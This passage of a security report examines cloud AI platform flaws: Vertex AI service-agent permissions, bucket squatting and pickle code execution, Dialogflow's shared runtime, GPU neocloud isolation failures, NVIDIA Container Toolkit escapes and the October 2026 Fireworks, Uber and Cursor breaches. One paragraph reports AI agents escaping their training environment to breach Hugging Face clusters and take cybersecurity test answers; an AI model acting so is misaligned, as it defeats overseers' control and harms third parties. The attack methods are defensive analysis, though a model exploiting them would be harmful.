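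By default, Google Cloud runs training code as the Custom Code Service Agent and serves finished models from containers that use a separate account. Google promises only that this second account can read the model's files. Customers cannot change its permissions, but they can replace it with an account of their own.

### Training jobs and stolen models

In November 2024, Unit 42's *ModeLeak* described two flaws, one in training and one in hosting. The training flaw concerned custom jobs, which run whatever code the customer supplies. To exploit it, an attacker needed only permission to create custom jobs in the victim's project. Unit 42's researchers started a job containing their own code, requested credentials from the metadata service, and received those of the Custom Code Service Agent. That account could list every service account in the project, open every BigQuery table, and create,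 read, change or delete any storage bucket.

In practice, permission to start a training job came with access to most of the project's data, though a company might reasonably have considered the permission modest. If Tarnside had hired a contractor to tune its claims model, the contractor could have read any payroll files that Tarnside kept in the same project. The researchers also found the addresses of some of Google's internal image repositories and downloaded images that their original account could not open. They could not establish how far that access went.

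An attacker needed no permissions to exploit the hosting flaw, but someone at the victim organisation had to deploy a poisoned model, perhaps one downloaded from a public collection. A model in Vertex AI's registry includes a reference to the container image that runs it, so deploying a stranger's model can also run their program. Unit 42 altered a model to run its own program and deployed it in a test project. The program gained the credentials of the serving account in the tenant project.

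That account had read-only access to every model that the customer project had deployed, including those of other teams. It could also copy adapters, the extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a language model. Google had disabled the export button for tuned language models in the test project, so an attacker could have copied adapters that the owner could not download.

Google's design relied on deployed models being unable to reach each other, but models within one customer's tenant project could. Unit 42 calls this a "model-to-model infection" risk, which is more than it demonstrated. Its malicious model copied other models in the project but did not change them, and the researchers did not reach any other company's models. Unit 42 reports that Google fixed both flaws but does not describe the fixes.

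### When a viewer can write

Fourteen months later, the Custom Code Service Agent appeared again in *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), published through the security company XM Cyber. The paper described two ways for a user with few permissions to take over a more powerful service agent.

One method used Ray, a library that spreads machine-learning work over many machines and that Google offers as a service on Vertex AI. The attacker needed an existing Ray cluster and an account with two read-only permissions, both included in the standard "Vertex AI Viewer" role. Google's web console showed such a user a link to a command line on the cluster's main machine, with full administrator rights. From there the user could obtain a token for the Custom Code Service Agent. The token allowed reading and writing in storage buckets, logs and BigQuery, but did not work for managing accounts and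 permissions. A user whom Tarnside had allowed only to view its Vertex AI resources could therefore have altered the data in its project.

The other way used Agent Engine, Vertex AI's service for hosting AI agents. The attacker needed permission to update an existing agent. An agent's tools are ordinary Python code, so the attacker could add hostile code to one of them. The next time anyone got the agent to use that tool, the code ran with the permissions of the Reasoning Engine Service Agent, which could read users' chat sessions, the agent's stored memories and the files in the project's buckets. The attacker did not need permission to write to the victim's storage, because Vertex AI accepted the new code from a public bucket in any account.

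Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program with more authority than its user uses that authority on the user's behalf. Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were "working as intended" but also passed their report to its product team. When Shparaga and Hasson published in January 2026, they knew of no planned fix and advised customers to restrict the permissions involved.

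Google's answer is defensible for Agent Engine. On almost any computer, anyone who can replace a program's code can use all of that program's permissions, so a customer should treat permission to update an agent as access to everything the agent can read. But Google is stricter elsewhere. For example, a user who copies a model with a customer-supplied account needs a separate permission to act as that account, and Shparaga and Hasson mention no such requirement for the default service agents. The answer is much weaker for Ray, because a company that gives someone a role called "Viewer" has no reason to expect that person can write.

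### Agents with too much access by default

Unit 42's *Double Agents*, published in March 2026, has almost the same title as the XM Cyber report and examines the same Reasoning Engine Service Agent. Unit 42 asked what would happen if an organisation deployed a malicious or compromised AI agent, rather than what an insider could do.

The researchers built such an agent and ran it on Agent Engine in a controlled environment. One of its tools fetched the service agent's credentials, which could read every storage bucket in the customer's project. By default, Google gave this access even to an agent that only converts currencies and doesn't need the company's files.

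The same credentials also gave the researchers access to restricted repositories in Google's part of the system, which ordinary customer accounts could not open. The researchers downloaded images at the core of the service that runs agents, and could list others they had not known about. In the tenant project they found the files Google had used to build their agent, which included the names of internal Google projects and buckets. When they tried one of those buckets, Google's systems denied them access. The credentials exposed some of Google's proprietary code, which might help someone look for further flaws, but Unit 42 did not report reaching another customer's data.

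Unit 42 also objected to the token's scopes, a separate limit on which Google services a token can be used with. The default scopes covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers could not edit them. These scopes were broader than the service agent needed, but they did not give the researchers access to anyone's email, because a token also needs permission for the particular mailbox or file, and the agent had none by default.

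Google responded mainly by revising its documentation to describe which accounts Vertex AI uses and by recommending that customers supply their own service account. It also changed the deployment process in its agent-building kit. In July 2026, Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* still listed the service agent's permission to read the project's storage. It also warned that anyone allowed to create this kind of agent can read the project's stored files through the service agent. The warning is clear, but it is on a reference page that lists many hundreds of permissions.

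Google has since built a better alternative, "agent identity", which gives each agent its own identity. Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* recommends the feature, which is still in preview. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, an agent with its own identity starts with access to models and to its own logs, metrics, sessions, memories and sandboxes. Google Cloud adds that other programs cannot impersonate the identity and that developers cannot create long-lived keys for it. Unless a customer chooses this option, its agents share the default service agent that both research teams took over.

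### An upload to a stranger's bucket

An attacker outside the victim's organisation could carry out the upload hijack that Unit 42 disclosed in June 2026 in *Pickle in the Middle*. The attacker could work from any Google Cloud project and needed to know only the victim's project ID, which outsiders can often find out. The victim did not have to grant any permission or download anything suspicious.

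The flaw was in how the SDK chose a staging bucket. If the engineer did not name a bucket, the SDK built a name from the project ID and the region, so anyone who knew both could work out the name. It then checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it. Using a technique researchers call bucket squatting, an attacker could create the bucket first, in another project, and open it to all Google Cloud users. The SDK would then upload the victim's model to the attacker's bucket.

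The attack worked only if the victim relied on the default bucket name and that bucket did not already exist in the region. A company that had already used default uploads in one region was therefore safe there, but could become vulnerable when it started work in another. An attacker could have created buckets in advance for one chosen company or for any number of known project IDs.

To run code, the attacker had to replace the uploaded model file before Vertex AI's service agent read it. Unit 42 measured a window of about 2.5 seconds. In its demonstration, a program detected the upload after 0.8 seconds and had swapped the file by 1.4 seconds, about a second before the service agent read the replacement at 2.46 seconds. The window is too short for a person to make the swap by hand, but a program would not need much luck. The test file was only 601 bytes, and the timing might differ for a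 large model. An attacker who missed the window would still have a copy of the victim's model, because the victim had uploaded it to the attacker's bucket.

The swap worked because of pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data, which many machine-learning developers use for models. Loading a pickle file can run code contained in it. When the victim deployed the model, the serving container loaded the attacker's file, and the code inside ran before the container checked what it had loaded. That code sent the serving account's credentials to the researchers.

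With those credentials, Unit 42 could read models from other deployments in the same tenant project, including one complete model with its trained weights. It could also see the names of all the victim's BigQuery datasets and tables and who had access to the datasets, though it did not report reading the tables. Logs in the tenant project revealed further details of Google's internal systems. *ModeLeak* had used a serving account of the same name to copy neighbouring models in 2024, so Google's earlier fix either had not covered this kind of access or had not lasted.

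Google received the report on 5 March 2026 and fixed the SDK in two stages. Version 1.144.0, released on 31 March, added a random string to the bucket name so an attacker could no longer predict it. Version 1.148.0, released on 15 April, added the missing check of bucket ownership. The second change matters because the ownership check still works if the bucket name leaks.

Google could not finish the repair on its own machines because the faulty code ran on its customers' computers. The Hacker News, a security news site, advised customers to check everywhere they had installed the SDK, including notebooks, automated build systems and live services. Yet at the end of October 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* for the platform had no entry for the upload hijack, so customers who relied on them would not have learned that they needed to update. Google had used a bulletin in February to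 tell customers to update the same SDK because of CVE-2026-2472, a flaw that could let an attacker run a script in a data scientist's notebook.

The upload hijack is easy to confuse with CVE-2026-2473, an earlier flaw in Vertex AI Experiments, a feature for tracking and comparing training runs. The earlier flaw also involved predictable bucket names and let an outsider steal or poison models and run code in another customer's environment. It affected SDK versions from 1.21.0 up to but not including 1.133.0. Google disclosed it on 20 February 2026 and told customers they did not need to do anything. Unit 42 found the upload hijack in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0, which already contained the fix for Experiments but still had another predictable bucket name.

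### One runtime for every chatbot

Dialogflow CX had a different weakness, which came from chatbots sharing the environment that ran their code. Companies use the service for customer support, banking and healthcare chatbots. Developers can add short Python programs, called Code Blocks, to a conversation, and Google runs them in an environment it manages. *Rogue Agent* (2026), by the data-security company Varonis, revealed that all the chatbots with Code Blocks in one customer project shared a single environment. Code running there could change the environment's files and connect freely to the internet.

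An attacker needed permission to edit the conversation instructions of one chatbot. Varonis used that chatbot's Code Block to replace the file that ran the Code Blocks of all the chatbots. The replacement could read each user's conversation history, send it elsewhere and make the chatbot show messages written by the attacker, such as a request to log in again. Google lets customers limit the editing permission to a single chatbot, so a customer would naturally assume that the damage would be limited to that chatbot too.

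The attacker could then restore the original Code Block, so the chatbot's settings looked normal while the altered file kept running. The customer's logs did not record the replacement. Varonis also found that the shared environment lay outside VPC Service Controls, a feature that customers use to keep data from leaving their cloud services. Customers who had set it up could still lose conversations through Code Blocks. The environment's metadata service also gave out a token, but for a Google account with few permissions.

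Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google first patched it in April 2026 and finished the fix in June, about seven months after the report, compared with six weeks for the upload hijack. Google told Axios that it knew of no compromised customers and that customers did not need to act (*Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*, 2026). Varonis wrote that both companies recommended checking for suspicious past edits. These checks are worth making, but they can show only who edited a chatbot, not what happened afterwards in the shared environment.

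Dialogflow, like Vertex AI, has had flaws that let users borrow a service's permissions. Tenable, another security company, reported that some chatbot tools ran with the broad permissions of Dialogflow's service agent. Someone who could edit a tool could use it to call other programs on Google Cloud that they had no permission to call directly. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-4764* lists another flaw, a missing permission check that could have let a logged-in user with certain roles take control of a whole project. Google had patched it by 15 March 2026.

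### Google's controls and the customer's own account

Unit 42's researchers had shown that they could read images from which Google's services start. Replacing one would be much more serious, because hostile code might then reach many customers at once. Google's strongest reply to *Double Agents* came when Unit 42 asked about this risk. It confirmed that the service agent could not alter production images and that nobody could override the controls preventing it. Unit 42 relied on Google's answer and did not test this itself.

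Google's security documentation also describes controls beneath the platform. Google fits its servers with Titan, a security chip of its own design that helps verify that a machine starts with approved firmware. An internal system called Binary Authorization for Borg checks that Google's production software comes from reviewed source code. These controls make it harder to tamper with a server or slip unauthorised code into production, but they would not have prevented the flaws described above, which required neither. The SDK's bucket check, for instance, was already flawed as Google's programmers wrote it.

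Outsourcing can also protect customers from software flaws. In 2023, researchers found vulnerabilities in TorchServe, a program for hosting models, that let anyone who could reach its management interface run code. Most ready-made TorchServe images, including Google's, left that interface open to outside requests by default. Google Cloud had not exposed the interface in its hosted deployments, so customers there did not have to act. Customers who ran the same images elsewhere had to secure the interface themselves.

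Google's main answer to over-broad defaults is the customer-supplied service account. A customer creates an account, gives it only the permissions a particular job or model needs, and attaches it in place of the default. Tarnside could let its training job read only the claim letters. If hostile code then stole the job's credentials, it would get the letters but not the payroll files.

Even when a customer supplies its own service account, Google Cloud uses Google's service agent to read and write data for batch inference, in which a model processes many stored inputs at once, and the default account to fetch container images. A customer can have at most 20 customer-supplied accounts per project, region and service, and each applies only where the customer attaches it. Such an account would not have stopped the custom-job attack of 2024, because an attacker with permission to create jobs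 could have started a new one and left the default account in place.

### What a careful customer could have avoided

The researchers carried out all the detailed demonstrations in their own projects, and none of the sources describes a real attack that used these flaws. According to The Hacker News, Unit 42 saw no exploitation of the upload hijack. Varonis knew of none for Dialogflow, and the GCVE (2026) database entry for CVE-2026-2473 lists exploitation as "none", based on an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The other Unit 42 reports and the XM Cyber report do not address exploitation. For Dialogflow, the absence of known victims is weak evidence that no attacks occurred, because customers' logs would not have shown the crucial step. Google may have better records of its own environment, but outsiders cannot check them.

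No harm is known to have occurred, so the claim that a platform is only as safe as its infrastructure must be based on what customers could have done to protect themselves.

| Flaw | Precaution open to the customer | What only Google could change |
|---|---|---|
| Custom jobs, 2024 | Let few people create jobs; keep unrelated data in another project | The default account's access to the whole project |
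| Model theft, 2024 | Check models before deploying them; test them in a separate project | The serving account's access to neighbouring models |
| Ray clusters, January 2026 | Take the two read permissions away from people who only need to look | The administrator command line offered to viewers |
| Agent Engine, January and March 2026 | Give each agent its own account; let few people update agents | The default permissions and the access to Google's repositories |
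| Upload hijack, June 2026 | Name a staging bucket that the customer owns | The missing ownership check |
| Dialogflow CX, July 2026 | Keep chatbots in separate projects, or avoid Code Blocks | The shared, writable environment and its internet access |

Customers could have taken some precaution against every flaw in the table, so the claim is too strong if it means that they were helpless. Some of these precautions are ordinary good practice. A company that separated its test and live environments, gave programs their own accounts and limited who could deploy code would have reduced the damage from several of the flaws without knowing they existed. Unit 42 recommends separating the two environments for this reason.

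Other precautions make sense mainly in hindsight. Engineers who specified a staging bucket were safe from the upload hijack, but they probably did it for tidiness, not because the default looked dangerous. Before January 2026, few administrators would have thought to remove read-only permissions from a read-only role. Under shared responsibility, customers set their own access policies, but they can do this sensibly only if the names of roles and permissions fairly indicate what they allow.

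The Dialogflow flaw best supports the claim. A careful customer would have used Google's tools to restrict each developer to one chatbot and to set a boundary around its own cloud services. One developer's account could still have exposed every chatbot in the project that used Code Blocks, and the boundary would not have stopped conversations from leaving.

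## Separation between customers on shared GPU clouds

The Dialogflow flaw let code from one chatbot interfere with other chatbots in the same customer's project. On a shared GPU cloud, the neighbouring program may belong to a different company. When Tarnside runs its car-damage model on rented GPUs, it depends on the provider to prevent other customers from accessing the claimants' photographs.

### The barriers between tenants

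The strongest barrier is a separate physical machine for each tenant, an arrangement called bare metal. Even then, tenants share networks, and each machine passes to someone else when its tenant leaves. Every server also has a management controller, a small built-in computer that the provider uses to restart or reinstall the server. A tenant who can reach other servers' controllers may be able to take over those servers.

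Many GPU servers contain an NVIDIA BlueField, a network card that is itself a computer and can enforce the rules that keep tenants apart. By default, the card treats the server's administrator as trusted. This suits a company's own data centre, but on a bare-metal cloud the administrator is usually the tenant the card is meant to restrict. Wiping the server's disk does not wipe the card, so one tenant's tampering could affect the next. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) checked only a handful of providers and reported at least one server that gave its tenant a path to the card.

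Virtual machines are cheaper than dedicated servers because several customers share one server, each with its own operating system. An attacker who breaks out of a virtual machine may gain control of the server and everything the other customers run on it. Containers use fewer resources than virtual machines, but all the containers on a host share its operating system. A flaw in that system, or in the privileged programs that start containers, can give an attacker control of the whole host. The cloud-security company Wiz advises providers never to rely on containers alone and to add a stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine.

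Network partitions control which machines can contact each other. An attacker who gets past one can contact other customers' machines but still has to break into them. A failure in storage permissions is worse because it can expose training data and weights directly.

In 2024, separation between customers failed at SAP AI Core, a service for training and running models from the German software company SAP. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes how researchers with an ordinary customer account started a training job and bypassed the limits on its network access. On the internal network they found six file stores that required no password and held customers' training data and code, with a folder for each customer. They also found a management server that accepted commands from anyone, and used it to take control of the cluster. This would have let them read the credentials that customers had given SAP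 for their accounts with other cloud providers. SAP fixed all the flaws by 15 May 2024, and Wiz wrote that the research had compromised no customer data.

### An uploaded model is a program

The SAP researchers could run their first piece of code without breaking in, because a training service is meant to run customers' code. Customers can also run code on a model host if it accepts models in a format that can contain code, such as pickle.

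Hugging Face, a company that stores and runs AI models, scanned uploaded pickle files and marked the dangerous ones. It still ran them, because many developers used the format. In 2024, researchers at Wiz copied GPT-2, a small public language model, and altered it to run their commands when Hugging Face loaded it. The altered model still answered ordinary questions. As in the Vertex AI attacks, the researchers' code requested credentials from the metadata service and received those of the underlying machine. They could then read secrets stored on the cluster, which could have given them access to other customers' models. They also found they could overwrite other customers' stored application images in another Hugging Face service, which hosts applications. Hugging Face worked with Wiz on the repairs and adopted Wiz's scanning products.

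Two years later, Hugging Face suffered a real attack through uploaded files. According to Nanos and colleagues, it began on 9 July 2026 and was carried out by AI agents that had escaped from their test environment while OpenAI was training them. The agents uploaded datasets whose description files made Hugging Face's machines expose credentials and run code. Within days they had administrator rights on several clusters, and they took the answers to a cybersecurity test from Hugging Face's production database. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on 13 July. Nanos and colleagues note that the cluster had no rule to reject containers with special privileges.

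A host can refuse pickle files and accept only formats that store numbers, but this doesn't help a service whose customers upload whole containers. Replicate, one such service, ran each customer's model beside a trusted program that passed it work. They had separate containers but shared a network connection, and the trusted program's traffic was unencrypted. In January 2024, researchers showed that a malicious model could use that connection to reach a central queue containing many customers' prompts. To prove it without touching other customers' data, they intercepted a request from their own second account and changed the answer, according to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*.

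Replicate's engineers already knew that they needed to encrypt this traffic. *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, by nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, explains that the engineers thought the containers' network isolation gave them more time, and had missed that the two containers shared a network. Replicate removed the models' low-level network access on 2 February 2024 and had encrypted the traffic by 20 February. It found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw.

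### One NVIDIA component in many clouds

Wiz's researchers later reached Replicate's queue another way, through software that Replicate had not written. A container needs the host's help to use a GPU, and this usually comes through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, a free shared library that intermediaries use and that comes installed on many ready-made machine images. The toolkit does some of its work with the host's privileges while a container is still starting, before all the usual restrictions are in place.

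The 2024 flaw, CVE-2024-0132, arose because the toolkit checked that a list of files lay inside the container, then attached them one at a time. Wiz found that a malicious image could make the first attachment change what the second file name referred to after the check, so that the toolkit attached the host's entire file system to the container. The attacker could read the host's files but not change them, and could also reach the host's own container service and order it to start a new container with full control of the machine. The attack only required the host to run an image the attacker had prepared, and AI hosts that accept customers' containers run customer-supplied images every day.

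NVIDIA released version 1.16.2 on 26 September 2024, less than four weeks after Wiz's report. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) told administrators on 3 October to install the latest version. Those who did so at once were still vulnerable because the patch was incomplete. NVIDIA closed the remaining gap, CVE-2025-23359, in version 1.17.4.

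Wiz estimated that the original flaw affected over 35% of cloud environments. Many of those were probably in little danger, since attackers have no easy way into an organisation that runs only its own images. The danger was much greater at AI hosts. Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) demonstrated this at two of them in *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*. At Replicate, they escaped from a model's container to the host, where they found the password to the central queue. At DigitalOcean's Paperspace service, they found credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines, which could be used to reach customers' secrets, source code and models. Both companies worked with Wiz to fix the problems.

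Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* disclosed a second serious flaw in the same toolkit in July 2025. While starting a container, the toolkit ran a privileged helper program that accepted settings from the container's image. One of these settings makes a program load extra code, so whoever prepared the image could run code with full rights on the host. NVIDIA fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-23266, in version 1.17.8 by keeping such settings away from the helper. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, includes a CISA assessment that lists exploitation as "none". CISA made the assessment three days after NVIDIA announced the flaw, so it does not cover any later exploitation.

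### Leaks through shared hardware

Wiz's researchers originally investigated whether a shared GPU would leak one customer's prompts or data to another. They set that question aside when they saw how many openings for attack the toolkit had, and an attacker might well do the same.

Hardware can still leak data between customers. Some GPUs do not clear part of their memory when one program finishes and another begins. Stealthium's slide deck *GPUs, the next frontier* gives the example of LeftoverLocals (CVE-2023-4969), which leaked about 181 megabytes for each query to a language model, enough to reconstruct the model's replies. Caches, which store recently used data for faster access, can leak information more indirectly. If two customers share a cache, one may be able to infer what data the other has used by timing its own requests.

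LeftoverLocals is a laboratory result and does not show that anyone has spied on a cloud customer this way. The attacker's program has to run on the same GPU as the victim's, which is hard to arrange on a large cloud. Providers can clear the memory between programs, partition a GPU in hardware or stop sharing GPUs between customers.

### What SemiAnalysis found at 25 providers

Nanos and colleagues wrote their report for SemiAnalysis, a research company that covers chips and data centres and rates GPU clouds. Most of the clouds it rates are "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. Between April and July 2026, its testers examined 32 clusters from 25 providers in detail, from the position of an ordinary tenant. They compared the installed software with the oldest versions that had no known serious flaws, looked for configuration mistakes and tried published attacks.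 They also interviewed providers and their customers. They did not search for new flaws, and some of the flaws they found had been public for more than three years.

The report describes failures of nearly every barrier but does not give the number of providers that failed, so no figure supports the "most" in its title. The sample could be biased in either direction. Providers that know they are being graded have reason to fix problems before the test, which may make the results look better than what customers normally get. The results may also look worse, because one provider said a network key was missing only because it had rushed to hand over a cluster that was not yet ready for customers.

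The worst case combined three weaknesses. The provider used vCluster, software that gives each tenant what looks like a separate cluster, but let tenants share the underlying machines. The provider's other software was more than two years out of date, and outsiders could reach a control program on each machine from the internet. In one afternoon, the testers built an attack that ran code in another tenant's environment. They demonstrated it on a second account that the provider set up for them. vCluster's maker replied in *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) that the provider had gone against its explicit recommendations. The maker has an interest in saying so, but Nanos and colleagues also blame the provider's setup.

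Another tenant on that cluster was a prominent inference provider that sold access to open models through OpenRouter. An intruder could have read prompts from the provider's users and perhaps altered the replies, as a malicious router can. Those users had chosen a router, and perhaps the inference provider, but probably did not know which GPU cloud the provider used.

A different provider gave its tenants a monitoring dashboard meant to show each only its own machines. The dashboard hid other tenants' records, but the credential it used could fetch everyone's. The testers used that credential to read logs and measurements belonging to banks, telephone companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency. The records included project names, storage use and the number of queries that models had received. They reveal much less than the agency's documents or prompts would, but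 they could help someone plan an attack.

Two more providers had misconfigured InfiniBand, the fast network that connects GPU servers. At one, the testers could see 532 names and endpoints, some belonging to other customers. At the other, they could see 80 machines, although their own four machines could not contact each other.

The testers also tried the 2025 NVIDIA flaw, about a year after the fix, and escaped from containers at several providers into a virtual machine. This extra barrier, which Wiz had recommended, limited the damage, although the testers did not try to break through it.

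Nanos and colleagues told every provider what they had found and gave each 90 days to fix it, and all of them met the deadline. The provider that had exposed the intelligence agency fixed its problem within a week, but the one with the vCluster problem needed repeated reminders over a few months. In some cases the only evidence of a fix is the provider's written assurance.

### The unnamed providers

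SemiAnalysis named Microsoft's Azure and the neocloud CoreWeave when it compared software versions, but it did not name the providers with the serious flaws. This was reasonable, since the providers had given the testers access and might refuse next time if they were publicly embarrassed. Naming a provider before it had fixed its flaws would also have helped attackers.

By the time the report came out, however, the providers had fixed the flaws or confirmed in writing that they had, and naming them then would have been better for customers. Wiz named Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP at the same stage. Customers who don't know that their provider was affected can't ask it whether anyone else found the flaw first, and don't know to replace their credentials. The users of the exposed inference provider are in the worst position, since they have no contract with the GPU cloud. When providers were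 slow or hostile, Nanos and colleagues privately told some of those companies' customers and investors, but the public did not learn which companies they were.

The company's later ratings, published in *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), put CoreWeave and Nebius in the top tier, Google Cloud and Oracle in the second and Azure in the third. The ratings also cover performance, reliability, support and price, so a low rating does not show that a provider has poor isolation.

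### Large clouds and small ones

The SemiAnalysis findings suggest that small providers often make basic mistakes, and some of their customers agree. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, wrote in November 2026 that some leading neoclouds "lack basic understanding of tenant isolation mechanisms". Prior (2026), in *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds*, reports that Wendell found only one neocloud he would trust with customers' work. This is one executive's opinion, and Databricks is a customer of the neocloud Nebius.

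Large clouds can afford more security staff and can spread the cost of a well-built barrier over many customers. They also get more help from outside researchers. Microsoft and Google pay six-figure sums for reports of the most serious flaws, while Together was the only neocloud Nanos and colleagues knew of that paid for reports at all. But large clouds can still fall behind on maintenance. The testers found an NVIDIA driver on Azure that was older than their recommended minimum.

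When a large cloud does fail, it can expose far more customers. Wiz's *CosmosEscape*, published in July 2026, describes a flaw in Cosmos DB, an Azure database service. The researchers sent a query to their own database that escaped its restrictions and ran code on a server shared by many tenants. There they found credentials leading to a key that could open every customer's database in the service, including those closed to the public internet. Microsoft's own databases for Teams and Copilot were potentially accessible too. The key also opened a directory in which an attacker could look up a chosen organisation. Paganini (2021), in *ChaosDB, a Critical Cosmos DB flaw affected thousands of Microsoft Azure Customers*, reported an earlier flaw in the service that gave any Azure user full control of other customers' databases.

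Microsoft blocked the 2025 attack within 48 hours of Wiz's report, faster than the smaller Replicate or SAP had managed.

| Service | Reported | First fix | Last reported fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicate | January 2024 | 2 February 2024 | 20 February 2024 |
| SAP AI Core | 25 January 2024 | 16 February 2024, which Wiz then bypassed | 15 May 2024 |
| Azure Cosmos DB | 20 November 2025 | 22 November 2025 | July 2026 |

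Microsoft took about eight months to finish because it had to replace a design that relied on a single key. It also searched its access logs and found no sign of an attacker, but this check only works if the provider has kept good logs. Three cases are too few to show that large companies respond faster, and SAP is also a large company.

The number of customers exposed at once matters less to Tarnside than it does to society. A flaw that exposes Tarnside's claim letters does Tarnside just as much harm if the provider has only 50 other customers. The likelihood that a failure will reach its own data matters more to Tarnside, but nobody has measured that for either kind of cloud. However, a single way into every customer's data attracts more capable attackers. Large clouds also have more complicated permissions, and as the Vertex AI flaws showed, a customer can grant too much access by accepting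 a default.

For a firm without security specialists, a large cloud is probably the safer choice, because the failures at small providers were so basic. The advantage is smaller for a customer that can check a provider's isolation and rent whole machines. According to Nanos and colleagues, leading AI companies rent from neoclouds on those terms and generally give the operator only read access to their systems. A whole machine from a competent small provider may well separate tenants better than a shared container on a well-known cloud.

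## Break-ins at AI intermediaries in October 2026

Security researchers found most of the flaws described so far, and they usually tested them in their own accounts. But in October 2026, attackers broke into a series of companies that AI developers rely on, and much of what they took belonged to those companies' customers. The case with the fullest public record is Fireworks AI, an inference provider founded in 2022 and based in San Mateo, California. Fireworks runs openly available models and also trains and tests models for customers. It has more than 10,000 customers, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026).

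### Two ways into Fireworks

On 6 October, Fireworks discovered that an outsider was using its internal credentials. In its first bulletin, published three days later, it reported that the intruder had reached the environment variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. An evaluation job tests a model on a set of questions and scores the answers. Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it runs, and developers often keep credentials there rather than in the code. The intruder could therefore obtain keys and tokens that customers had stored with Fireworks, some of which presumably opened other companies' systems. If Tarnside had tested its claims model there, the intruder might have obtained the key to its store of claim letters.

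According to David's *Fireworks AI Breach* (2026), Fireworks wrote at the time that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or live queries. Fireworks hired Unit 42 to investigate, and on 9 November it reported in a second bulletin that the intruder had reached account and billing information. For a limited set of customers, the intruder had also reached secrets, datasets and the weights of unfinished models.

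By then, the intruder had broken in a second time. A cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines had a security incident on 23 October. The next day, the intruder reached the machines through that provider and ran an unauthorised job on them. Greig quotes Fireworks as writing that this "led to additional customer data impact". The intruder could have taken the datasets on 24 October, so the first bulletin may have been accurate when Fireworks published it.

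In the second entry, Fireworks was the customer of an intermediary that failed. The damage also depended on how Fireworks had set up its own systems, because an intruder on a development machine should not be able to reach customers' data. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, draws the same lesson about separating development networks from live ones.

According to 杨's summary of the November bulletin, the stolen billing information included addresses, invoices, account balances and records of customers' computing use. The intruder could also see the names, descriptions and creation dates of items that customers had set up on the platform. Fireworks does not store payment card numbers.

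Fireworks found no impact on three of its products, Inference, Training SDK and Nexus, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026). By default these products keep no customer data after use, and Fireworks had no evidence that live queries, prompts or answers had leaked. Keeping no data protects old queries, but an intruder could still read new ones as they pass through, so the assurance about live traffic is only as reliable as the logs that Fireworks and Unit 42 examined.

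Fireworks reported the attack to the police and replaced the affected credentials. It also removed unnecessary permissions, limited the routes between its networks and moved some training jobs to a more isolated environment. It temporarily turned off the self-service tools for uploading and downloading datasets. It detected the second entry on the day it happened and saw no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems after 25 October. In mid-November, David noted that Fireworks had still not explained how the intruder first got the company's internal credentials.

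### Uber's drivers

Uber had given Fireworks access to drivers' personal information, including driver's licence details. According to David's account of Uber's notice to Iowa's attorney general, the data were in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks. The attacker entered this environment on 7 October with Fireworks' valid credentials, and Uber's alerts did not go off. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the data connections the same day.

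Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026) gives a different location, Uber's account with the provider. The location affects who could have noticed and stopped the theft. David's version seems more likely, since Uber would normally have alerts on its own cloud storage and few or none inside Fireworks. If David is right, the first bulletin could have been accurate in reporting no known access to customers' datasets at Fireworks, even while an attacker was using Fireworks' credentials to read a customer's data elsewhere.

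Fireworks had started to contain the attack on 6 October, a day before the attacker read Uber's data. It might have prevented this theft if it had immediately warned every customer that had given it access to their storage. Fireworks may not have known on the first day which credentials the attacker held, but a customer can cancel a key in minutes and issue a new one later if the warning proves unnecessary.

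Uber filed its notices with state authorities on 10 November. Bot Mutiny reports that they list about 7,870 people in three states. Uber has not given a total. It has found no misuse of the data so far and is offering the drivers free credit monitoring. Licence details remain useful for identity fraud for years, so a month without known misuse is only mildly reassuring.

### Cursor's tampered extension

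Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, used Fireworks for training and inference. It had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket containing traces of coding sessions, which record what users asked an agent to do and how it responded. Most of the traces dated from 2025. They came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, a setting that stops Cursor from using their data for training.

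An attacker obtained that key from Fireworks and copied the traces, according to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November. A few traces contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used these credentials to get into some of Cursor's online business tools and gained access to archived source code, customer-support emails, summaries of agent conversations and more credentials, including some that users had sent to the support team.

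One of the stolen credentials let the attacker write to the cache from which users download extensions, or editor add-ons, in Cursor's marketplace. On 29 October, the attacker put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension into the cache, where they stayed for about 11 hours. Anthropic had not published the altered copies, and they never appeared in the public collection from which Cursor's marketplace takes its extensions.

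Cursor had made the bucket read-only, so the attacker could not alter the traces but could still use the credentials in them. Cursor found API credentials belonging to fewer than 0.01% of its customers, and the traces covered fewer than 0.05% of its users outside Privacy Mode. These percentages are a fair measure of how many customers lost data directly, but they understate the danger because the attacker needed only a few working credentials to reach the marketplace.

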